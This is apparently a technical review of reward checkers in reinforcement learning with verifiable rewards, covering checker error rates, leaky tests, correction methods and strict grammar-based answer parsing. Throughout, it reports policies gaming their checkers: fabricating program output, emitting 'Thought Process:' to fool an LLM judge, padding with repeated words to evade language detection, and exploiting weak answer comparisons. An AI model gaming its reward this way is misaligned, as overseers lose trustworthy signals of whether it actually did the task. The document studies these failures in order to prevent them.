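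The two keywords had very different effects because each came with different behavior. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then usually solved the sum. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up an output block containing an arbitrary number. The model couldn't run the program, so its answer was usually wrong.

The collapse also shows a limit of the theory for random errors. These keyword checkers never rejected a right answer, so $b$ was always 0 and $J = 1 - a$ could never be negative. In that case the theory predicts slow learning or no change, but the policy's accuracy fell from about 20% to below 1%.

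### Which accepted features do damage

Egashira and colleagues measure how a feature relates to correctness with what they call its conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain feature $t$, a set $S_t$, and average the advantages $A^*$ that a perfect checker would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

If right responses contain the feature more often than wrong ones, $C(t)$ is positive. If wrong responses contain it more often, it is negative.

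They then planted 3-word phrases instead of single keywords. From 10,240 responses by the untrained OLMo model, they collected phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of responses. For each of about sixty of these phrases, they trained a separate policy against a checker that accepted any response containing that phrase.

| Phrase | Responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
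|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To solve the sum without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt and not answer |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. The policy learned them along with correct working, and then earned the reward even when it made a mistake. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage were destructive when common and nearly harmless when rare. Egashira and colleagues explain that in the rare case most rewards still went to right answers, which seldom contained the phrase, so the phrase died out.

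A designer could estimate both quantities before training by sampling the untrained policy, but would need to know which responses were right and which features the checker wrongly accepts. The evidence for this pattern also comes from only one model, one task and one run per phrase, and even the "rare" phrases appeared in one response in twenty.

The same checker error can ruin training for one policy and not affect another. A checker that accepted "python" as a correct answer made training collapse for both base models, but it had no effect on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote "python" during training. The damage also depends on how consistently the checker makes the error. When it accepted "python" only half the time, the policies didn't exploit it and learned almost normally, probably because they were earning more reward by solving the sums before the habit could form.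 When it accepted "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely.

Policies also learn to exploit the errors of real checkers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025, cited by Gupta and Joshi) describes a policy trained against a language model judge that tended to approve generic openings. In the end, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned reader, which approved answers with no content, is another case.

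When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth step of the decimal experiment, the plateaus mostly turned into delays. Preventing a collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. The policies usually still kept the feature that the imperfect checker accepted and combined it with correct working. The imperfect checker then rewarded everything, so the policies learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

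### What false negatives cost

Strictness seemed to do almost no harm in the decimal experiment, but the table contains an exception. When the checker accepted right answers only in responses containing `\[`, OLMo reached 84.6%, almost 9 points below the result with a perfect checker, while Qwen lost only half a point. Of the planted errors, this one is closest to an ordinary strict checker, which also requires a response to contain a certain mark.

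A policy can also learn to avoid false negatives through unwanted behavior. In one test, Egashira and colleagues gave no reward for right answers written in English. At first the checker rejected nearly everything, so $J$ was close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that fooled the language-detection software. Both then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than usual. These runs did well on the true reward, which depends only on the number, but a user who asked in English would get an answer in Chinese or one padded with repeated words.

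Gupta and Joshi mention a milder case in which policies learned to append a box to pass Math-Verify. If the boxed answer is right, a designer who wants a box would probably want this behavior.

False negatives can also interact with false positives. When a checker rejected English and accepted any response containing "Certainly", Qwen again switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its learning was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

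The policy can avoid a false negative only by changing something it controls. It can learn to drop a full stop or reduce a fraction, but it can't turn a correct answer that is a set into a number. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a checker rejects every answer in a domain, the policy gets no useful signal there and can at best stay the same. The string normaliser in Xin's audit comes close to this, since it rejected every answer that was a set.

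A checker's natural errors are usually not uniform, so it's better to split its false-negative rate into two figures, one for answers the policy could write differently and one for those it could not.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

A wrong program that passes an exercise's tests once will pass them every time, so these errors are systematic and might be expected to cause a plateau. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* using MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each.

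Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct twice on the same 250 exercises. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other for passing a replacement set of about 105 tests per exercise, which seldom overlapped with the originals. Everything else was the same, and Zhang trained each version for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang chose the main comparison, and the largest difference that would count as negligible, before seeing any results.

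The policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 exercises that neither version had trained on, scored with the extra tests, they were 0.20 points behind. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind, inside the 1.5-point margin set in advance. Both versions had improved. The leak inflated the reward measured during training but had little effect on what the policies learned.

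The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, so the policies weren't learning to produce such programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 of them and found that only 47.57% were really wrong. The extra tests had wrongly failed the rest, for reasons such as invalid inputs, time limits, or checks that rejected correct code.

Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made and taught it no new ones. Untrained models produced the same wrong outputs on most of the worst exercises. In the largest group of persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, which would be unexpected if the policy had settled on a trick. When both right and wrong programs in a group passed, they earned the same advantage, so training did not favour the wrong ones. Only groups in which every passing program was wrong pushed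 the policy firmly towards wrong programs, and they made up 11.9% of the groups with any passing program.

The contrast with the decimal sums probably arises because some tricks work on more problems than others. The word "python" earned the reward on every sum. A program that mishandles empty lists looks like an honest attempt and earns the reward only on exercises whose tests don't include an empty list, so a policy can't learn one habit that exploits all the gaps in the tests.

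The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might find tricks that work on many exercises, although wrong programs didn't increase when training continued to 800 steps either. On the unseen exercises with leaky original tests, the policies trained on the original tests ended 1.60 points behind, but Zhang found this only after looking at the data, and it didn't replicate clearly in two other models. Zhang's training-side results did replicate. In all three models, 16 responses per exercise, sampled before training, were enough to predict where most of the undeserved rewards would go.

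### What the training record can't show

Zhang found the inflated reward by scoring the same programs with a second set of tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that some outside information of this kind is necessary.

If the checker never rejects a right answer, every response is either right, wrong but accepted, or wrong and rejected. A policy's reward is the share of its responses that the checker accepts. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of responses and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are right. If the checker later accepts 60% and three tenths of those are wrong, only 42% are right. The reward has risen by 10 percentage points while accuracy has fallen by 3.

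For each group of responses, let $s$ be the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters most increases the group's log-probability. Write $s_G$ for the right responses, $s_H$ for the accepted errors and $s_N$ for the rejected ones, and let $q$ be the share of errors among accepted responses. That share grows exactly when

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

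The first term is positive if the changes that make right responses more likely than rejected ones also make accepted errors more likely than right ones. It can also be negative, in which case ordinary learning makes accepted errors less likely relative to right responses. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so accepted errors can make further accepted errors more likely. The condition applies only to one moment in training, because every quantity in it changes as the policy does.

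The training record alone cannot show whether a checker accepts wrong responses. Two worlds could have the same checker and the same policy, with every accepted response right in one and some wrong in the other. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so it produces the same responses, rewards and updates with the same probabilities in both worlds. No program can distinguish the two worlds from this record, however much the developers log. Moya and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that no correction based only on the record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing right answers.

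The theorem does not apply to a developer who reads the responses, since reading them brings in knowledge of what a right answer looks like. But it does mean that a smoothly rising reward is not evidence that the checker is sound. The paper's remedy is to have someone label a sample of accepted responses and use the labels to adjust the update. In its experiments, including one with a language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased right answers.

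### Correcting for a known error rate

If the error rates are known, a developer can leave the checker as it is and change the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes two ways to do this. The first, called backward correction, reverses the formula for the expected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

In the earlier example, a response that the lenient checker accepts gets 1.02 and one that it rejects gets −0.05, so right responses average 1 and wrong ones average 0.

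With group-relative advantages, however, backward correction has no effect, because they cancel any shift or rescaling of the rewards. The researchers therefore pass the corrected values directly to the update without normalising them. The correction also becomes unstable when $J$ is small, because it divides by $J$.

Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate $b$. It gives each rewarded response a weight of $b$ and each unrewarded one a weight of $b - 1$. For the strict checker, with $b = 0.15$, the weights are 0.15 and −0.85. A right response earns the reward 85% of the time, so its average weight is 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0. A wrong response has an average weight of $-J$, here −0.85. Training therefore lowers the probability of wrong responses, which raises the probability of right ones because the probabilities must add up to 1.

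To estimate $b$ during training, the researchers sent a random sample of the rule's rejections to the model reader TinyV and counted how many it overturned. With the forward correction, four policies scored between 1.4 and 2.4 points higher on average than with the rule alone.

In a harder test, the researchers made the error rates depend on format. They rewarded 20% of wrong answers at random, and rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats but 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals or answers without a box. After uncorrected training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6%, down from 20.3% before training, even though $J$ was positive for both groups of formats. The forward correction raised the score to 31.9% and the backward correction to 31.2%.

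The test still leaves out the most dangerous errors, which are false positives the policy can learn to trigger. A policy could learn to avoid the riskier formats, but it could not add a feature that would earn an undeserved reward. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tests either correction against such errors. They also cite Zhu and Kang's *Noisy Data Is Destructive* (2026), where the reference answers were wrong in the same way the model tended to be. The forward correction failed there even with the true error rates.

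### How widely the findings apply

Gupta and Joshi compared 58 studies and reached much the same view as Egashira and colleagues, adding that systematic errors a policy can't trigger gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm. They think the type of error explains most of the apparent contradictions in the literature. For example, one paper that calls an imperfect checker good enough flipped rewards at random, while another that calls noisy data destructive used wrong reference answers.

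The papers leave open a disagreement that affects how strict a checker should be. Plesner and colleagues advise developers to put precision first, avoiding false positives even if that means more false negatives. Rad and colleagues advise them to maximise $J$. When the policy can't influence the checker's errors, $J$ is the better guide, as long as developers also account for how often the policy is right. $J$ becomes misleading once a false positive has a feature that the policy can reproduce, and a single error rate measured before training doesn't show whether such a feature exists.

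The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Some of the MATH-500 problems appear to have been in Qwen2.5-Math's training data, which casts doubt on results that use both. Several important findings come from a single run, or from one policy paired with one judge. The studies also differ so much in their models and budgets that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of the effects. They found audits of checkers for long tasks in which a model uses tools, but no study that trained a policy against such a checker to see what its errors do.

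## Building a checker that is definite about what it accepts

*The Postel Principle Patch* recommends writing down which inputs a program accepts and generating the parser from that description. A designer can build a reward checker the same way. The printer problem, whose reference answer is 1250, can illustrate every step.

### Declaring the format

In one experiment, Moya and colleagues accepted a response only if it contained exactly one "Final answer:" field, on its last nonempty line, followed by twelve digits that were each 1 or 2. This rule is worth copying because the checker looks in only one place and never has to choose between two matches. The policy can write almost anything above the last line, so the format barely constrains its reasoning.

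For the printer problem, a number takes the place of the twelve digits:

```
line   = "Final answer: " number ["."] {" "}
number = ["-"] whole ["." digits]
whole  = digits | lead "," three {"," three}
digits = digit {digit}
lead   = nonzero [digit] [digit]
three  = digit digit digit
```

Square brackets mark an optional part, curly braces mark a part that may occur zero or more times, and a vertical bar separates alternatives.

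This grammar requires exactly three digits after a comma, so "1,2" and "3,14" don't fit. The leading group can't start with a zero, because many Europeans write one eighth as "0,125", which would otherwise be parsed as 125. The same writers could still use "1,250" to mean 1.25, and only the prompt can settle which number is meant.

So the prompt has to state the format too: "End with one line such as 'Final answer: 42'. Give one number, using a full stop as the decimal point and commas only to separate thousands. Don't write 'Final answer:' anywhere else."

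Before training, the designer runs every reference answer through the `number` rule. A reference of 1/3 doesn't match it, so no response to that question could earn the reward. The designer can add fractions to the grammar or drop the question.

### The checker in pseudocode

```
function check(response, finished, reference):
    if not finished:
        return UNREADABLE, "reached the length cap"

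    fields = count of "final answer:" in lowercase(response)
    if fields == 0:
        return UNREADABLE, "no answer field"
    if fields > 1:
        return UNREADABLE, "repeated answer field"

    value = match_whole(line, last nonempty line of response)
    if value is nothing:
        return UNREADABLE, "last line does not fit the grammar"

    if value == reference:
        return CORRECT
    return INCORRECT
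```

The checker first tests whether the response hit the length cap, because a truncated answer can still fit the grammar. If the cap cuts a response off after "Final answer: 12", the checker would otherwise grade 12.

`match_whole` has to match the entire line. MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses describes a web program that should accept only letters and digits as the name of a language. Its pattern searches for them anywhere in the input, so any text containing even one letter passes, including an attack. A reward checker that searches for a fragment likewise finds 1250 in "Final answer: 1250 or 1200", while one that matches the whole line rejects that answer. OpenSSF's *Correctly Using Regular Expressions for Secure Input Validation* gives the general rule that a program expecting an integer should accept only integers.

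The comparison uses exact decimal numbers. 1250.0 equals 1250, 1250.0001 doesn't, and there is no tolerance for a policy to exploit.

The table shows the checker's results for four responses, with a slash for each line break. The last column shows the results of another checker, which deletes commas and takes the last number.

| Response | Verdict | Last-number checker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 25 = 1250 / Final answer: 1,250 | Correct | Reward |
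| 50 × 25 = 1200 / Final answer: 1200 | Incorrect | No reward |
| Final answer: 1200 / No, 50 × 25 = 1250 / Final answer: 1250 | Unreadable: repeated answer field | Reward |
| Final answer: 1250 / I multiplied 25 by 50. | Unreadable: last line does not fit | No reward |

The third and fourth responses both contain the right number, so a designer who cares only about the number would call both rejections false negatives. Rejecting the third removes any gain from marking several candidates. The policy can still revise its answer any number of times, provided it marks an answer once, at the end.

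Counting the field in lower case also catches "final answer: 1200" in the middle of the working. However, the checker then rejects responses in which the policy repeats the instruction while reasoning. A policy can learn to stop doing that, so this will probably only cause a delay.

### What to do with the unreadable ones

NVIDIA's math checker returns only 1.0 or 0.0, so a missing answer field gets the same score as a wrong answer, though the missing field calls for a better prompt and the wrong answer for more training.

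The third verdict, unreadable, still needs a reward. Leaving unreadable responses out of the group because the checker can't tell whether they are correct opens a loophole. For example, if sixteen responses include 4 correct, 6 incorrect and 6 unreadable, only the 10 readable ones would be scored.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable earns 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
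| Unreadable left out of the group | +1.22 | −0.82 | 0 |

If the checker leaves unreadable responses out of the scoring, a policy whose answer is likely to be wrong does better by garbling the last line than by giving a number. Scoring unreadable responses 0 removes that incentive and makes the format a condition of the reward.

*VeriLogic* (2026), a method for training models on logical proofs, combines the two treatments. An unparseable final answer earns no answer reward. If one line of argument in the response is unparseable, its rewards and token mask are set to zero, which presumably removes its tokens from that part of the update. A separate format reward is zero for any violation, so the model still loses reward for breaking the layout.

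The checker should log each unreadable response with the reason it couldn't be read, its last line, the question and the training step. If the share of unreadable responses falls steadily, the policy is learning the format. If it stays high on particular questions, the grammar probably lacks something that those answers need.

Checkers that do algebra benefit from a fourth label for crashes and timeouts, which are faults in the checker. Xin caught them by running every comparison in its own process with a five-second limit. Xin also recommends publishing a checker's coverage, the share of inputs on which it returns a verdict, next to its accuracy.

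### Teaching the format first

A strict checker causes the most trouble at the start of training, when few responses are readable. *Spatial-SSRL* (2025) uses spatial puzzles to train models that take images as input, with five responses per group. On the hardest puzzles, fewer than 5% of the base model's responses were in a valid format. If exactly 5% were valid and responses were independent, 77% of groups would contain no valid response. In preliminary runs, training directly from the base model was unstable and the reward collapsed.

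The researchers then trained the model to imitate about 3,600 formatted examples, 4.4% of their dataset, before reinforcement learning. Format compliance soon settled above 95%, so they weighted format at only 0.1 and accuracy at 0.9 in the reward.

Two other papers report the same difficulty. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar warm start, needed because missing tags made it unclear what to reward. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), on hateful memes, argues that reinforcement learning alone does not easily teach the layout and the task together.

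These reports are in some tension with Zeng and colleagues' finding that imitation before reinforcement learning lowered a model's final accuracy, perhaps because it taught the model to reason briefly. A designer could try to teach only the layout through imitation training on the untrained policy's own samples, keeping their reasoning and adding the answer line in the declared form, though none of these papers tests this.

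### Restricting generation to the grammar

A program can also make malformed answers impossible. Before the model picks each token, the program works out which tokens could continue a valid string and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then rescales the rest to add up to 1. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$, a valid answer $Y$ that had probability $P(Y)$ now has

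$$P_G(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Suppose that after "Final answer: " a model gives probability 0.6 to 1250, 0.1 to 1200 and 0.3 to the word "about". The grammar rules out "about", which leaves a total probability $Z$ of 0.7. Dividing by $Z$ raises 1250 to 0.86 and 1200 to 0.14. $Z_t$ can't exceed 1 at any step $t$, so no valid answer becomes less likely. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) use this in *Constrained Decoding* to prove that the restriction can't lower expected accuracy, as long as the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the grammar includes the right answer.

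The theorem counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) describes how forcing a model to follow a grammar can change such an answer's meaning. The model would have begun with "great" or "huge", but the grammar contains neither. Among the remaining words, "real" is slightly more likely than "major", so the model picks "real". The valid continuation is then "real disaster" instead of "major success", the opposite of what the model would have written.

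Requiring a strict output format can lower a model's scores. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked ten models to write whole responses, reasoning included, in formats such as JSON and LaTeX. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B solved 84.0% of MATH-500 in free text. Its score fell by 9.1 points when the prompt asked for JSON, and by 15.6 when a grammar also enforced it. Across six open models, the request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and the grammar lowered them by a further 1.6. Three recent closed models lost almost nothing when the prompt only asked for a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59.4 points on MATH-500 when an XML grammar enforced the format.

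Nguyen and colleagues agree that the prompt causes most of the harm, but in their experiments on eleven open models, output constrained by a grammar matched or beat free output. The scoring probably explains much of the difference between the two papers' results. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning apart from formatting, so when an answer didn't parse, they looked for it in other ways. Making answers readable therefore couldn't raise the grammar's score. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for an answer they couldn't extract, just as a strict checker gives none, so their result is more relevant here.

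Their largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from limiting the answer field to plausible values. In one task the model joins the last letters of four names, so the grammar allowed exactly four letters. Forcing the model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think step by step" usually helped too, but it lowered one model's score on the 2026 AIME by 6.6%.

*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) finds that structure hurts mostly when a model has to produce it while still solving the problem, and that weaker models need to reason freely first on hard problems. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) adds that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters can spend much of their effort on following a rigid layout, and risk putting a wrong answer in a valid one. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that lets the model write freely and applies the grammar only to the final answer. In Nguyen and colleagues'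 tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens, whereas having a second model reformat the response nearly doubled the token count. The example grammar suits this method because it covers only the last line.

Training also requires choosing which probabilities the update uses. If the grammar allows only one next token, that token's restricted probability is 1 no matter what probability the model gave it, and the update can't raise it. The model would then never learn the layout and would always need the grammar. Tuccio and colleagues restrict generation but compute the update with the unrestricted probabilities, which still reflect the low probability the model gave a token. Their Llama models gained 9.8 points on average over the untrained models under the same grammar. But the rewards came from a frozen copy of the model, so this isn't a test of training against a checker.

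### Allowing harmless variation

The easiest way to reject fewer correct answers over formatting is to accept more variations in the grammar itself. The example already allows trailing spaces, a final full stop and thousands commas. Many models also often write the answer line in bold, and the designer can check a few hundred responses from the untrained policy to see whether this one does. If so, the designer adds a rule for the asterisks.

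A grammar that accepts several forms of a line is still different from a fallback rule, because each line it accepts has one value, regardless of which form the line uses or what else is in the response. A new form is safe to add if it keeps that property and the policy gains nothing by choosing it. The designer should add new forms before training, since adding them partway through also changes what the reward means.

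### Testing the checker

Xin's method of rewriting reference answers works on a single checker as well as on four, and needs no labelled responses. A checker with three verdicts passes the test if it never marks a rewrite incorrect when the meaning is preserved, or correct when the meaning has changed.

| Change to "Final answer: 1250" | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces at the end | Same | Correct |
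| 1250.0 | Same | Correct |
| 1.25 × 10^3 | Same | Unreadable |
| 1251 | Different | Incorrect |
| 12,50 | Different | Unreadable |
| 1250 or 1200 | Different | Unreadable |

The checker passes. The third row breaks neither rule, but the designer has to decide whether scientific notation belongs in the grammar. It doesn't for a printer, though it probably does for a physics dataset. The test set should include large numbers, where a relative tolerance accepts off-by-one answers.

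Training and evaluation should use the same parser, kept in one versioned file. Otherwise a policy can gain reward by moving its answer to where the training checker reads it, even though the evaluation checker reads from somewhere else. Xin recommends that papers name the checker, its version, its extraction settings and the runtime it uses. In the audit, Xin had to pin one parsing component to a specific version because its behaviour differs between releases.

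A shared parser can't detect its own mistakes, so people still need to read a sample of the responses that received each verdict. The parser is also unfair to models that weren't trained on the format. A second, lenient score is useful for these models, and the gap between the two scores measures how much they lose to formatting.

### Where leniency is the better choice

Lee and colleagues scored their models leniently. They tried to parse the structured answer, then searched for it with patterns. On MATH-500 they also used a language model as judge, because rules kept missing correct answers inside markup. The models weren't trained on these scores, so they couldn't learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

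The same holds for most deployed software. An application requests JSON from a model and gets an object with a missing closing brace. Rejecting the object gives an error to a user who did nothing wrong, and it doesn't improve the model's later output. Postel would have advised adding the brace, and here he would be right.

The application should repair only finished responses and ask again for unfinished ones. If the length cap stops a response at `{"pages": 12` when the model was about to write 1250, adding the brace produces valid JSON with the wrong number. The application should also pass on the repaired text and discard the original, so that every later program reads the same thing. If the developer later trains on responses that the repair step let through, the selection pressure comes back.

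A checker can be definite about what it accepts even when a task has many right answers. In *Learning to Correct* (2026), a maze has many solutions, but each is a string of the letters U, D, L and R, and the checker simulates the moves to see whether they reach the goal. Essays and summaries have no such compact grammar. For tasks like these, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses a language model as judge. A single yes or no can be noisy when a prompt makes several demands, so the judge decides on each demand separately, and a response that meets only some of them earns partial credit. A designer can still be definite about where the answer begins and ends, and leave only its content to the judge.

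### What strict parsing can't fix

If the stored reference answer to the printer problem is 1200 instead of the correct 1250, the example checker always rejects 1250 and rewards 1200. The grammar can't catch this error because it only detects malformed references. The log helps a little by recording when the checker repeatedly rejects the same well-formed answer from a policy. When that happens, someone should work out the problem by hand.

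The parser also accepts well-formed guesses. On a question with four options, the chance that at least one of sixteen blind guesses is right is 99%, and the lucky guesses get the same advantage as correct answers reached by careful reasoning. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the chance is 1.6%. The choice of question therefore affects how often guesses are rewarded much more than the parser does. Restricting generation to a grammar may increase guessing, because a model with no answer still has to produce one.

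The comparison can also be too weak, as it was in the experiment that supplied the "Final answer:" rule. The model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, had to replace six digits according to a table and write out the resulting twelve digits. Moya and colleagues checked the format strictly but compared only the last two digits. They put a hint in each prompt with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and had also shown the model examples of copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, up from 69.5%, but the share with all twelve digits right had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. Nearly every accepted response had one answer field, on the last line, with twelve valid digits, but the answer was wrong.

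Extra labels fixed this, which a stricter format could not have done. In runs that used exact labels for a random quarter of the accepted responses (about 72 per run), 95.2% of the final answers were correct.
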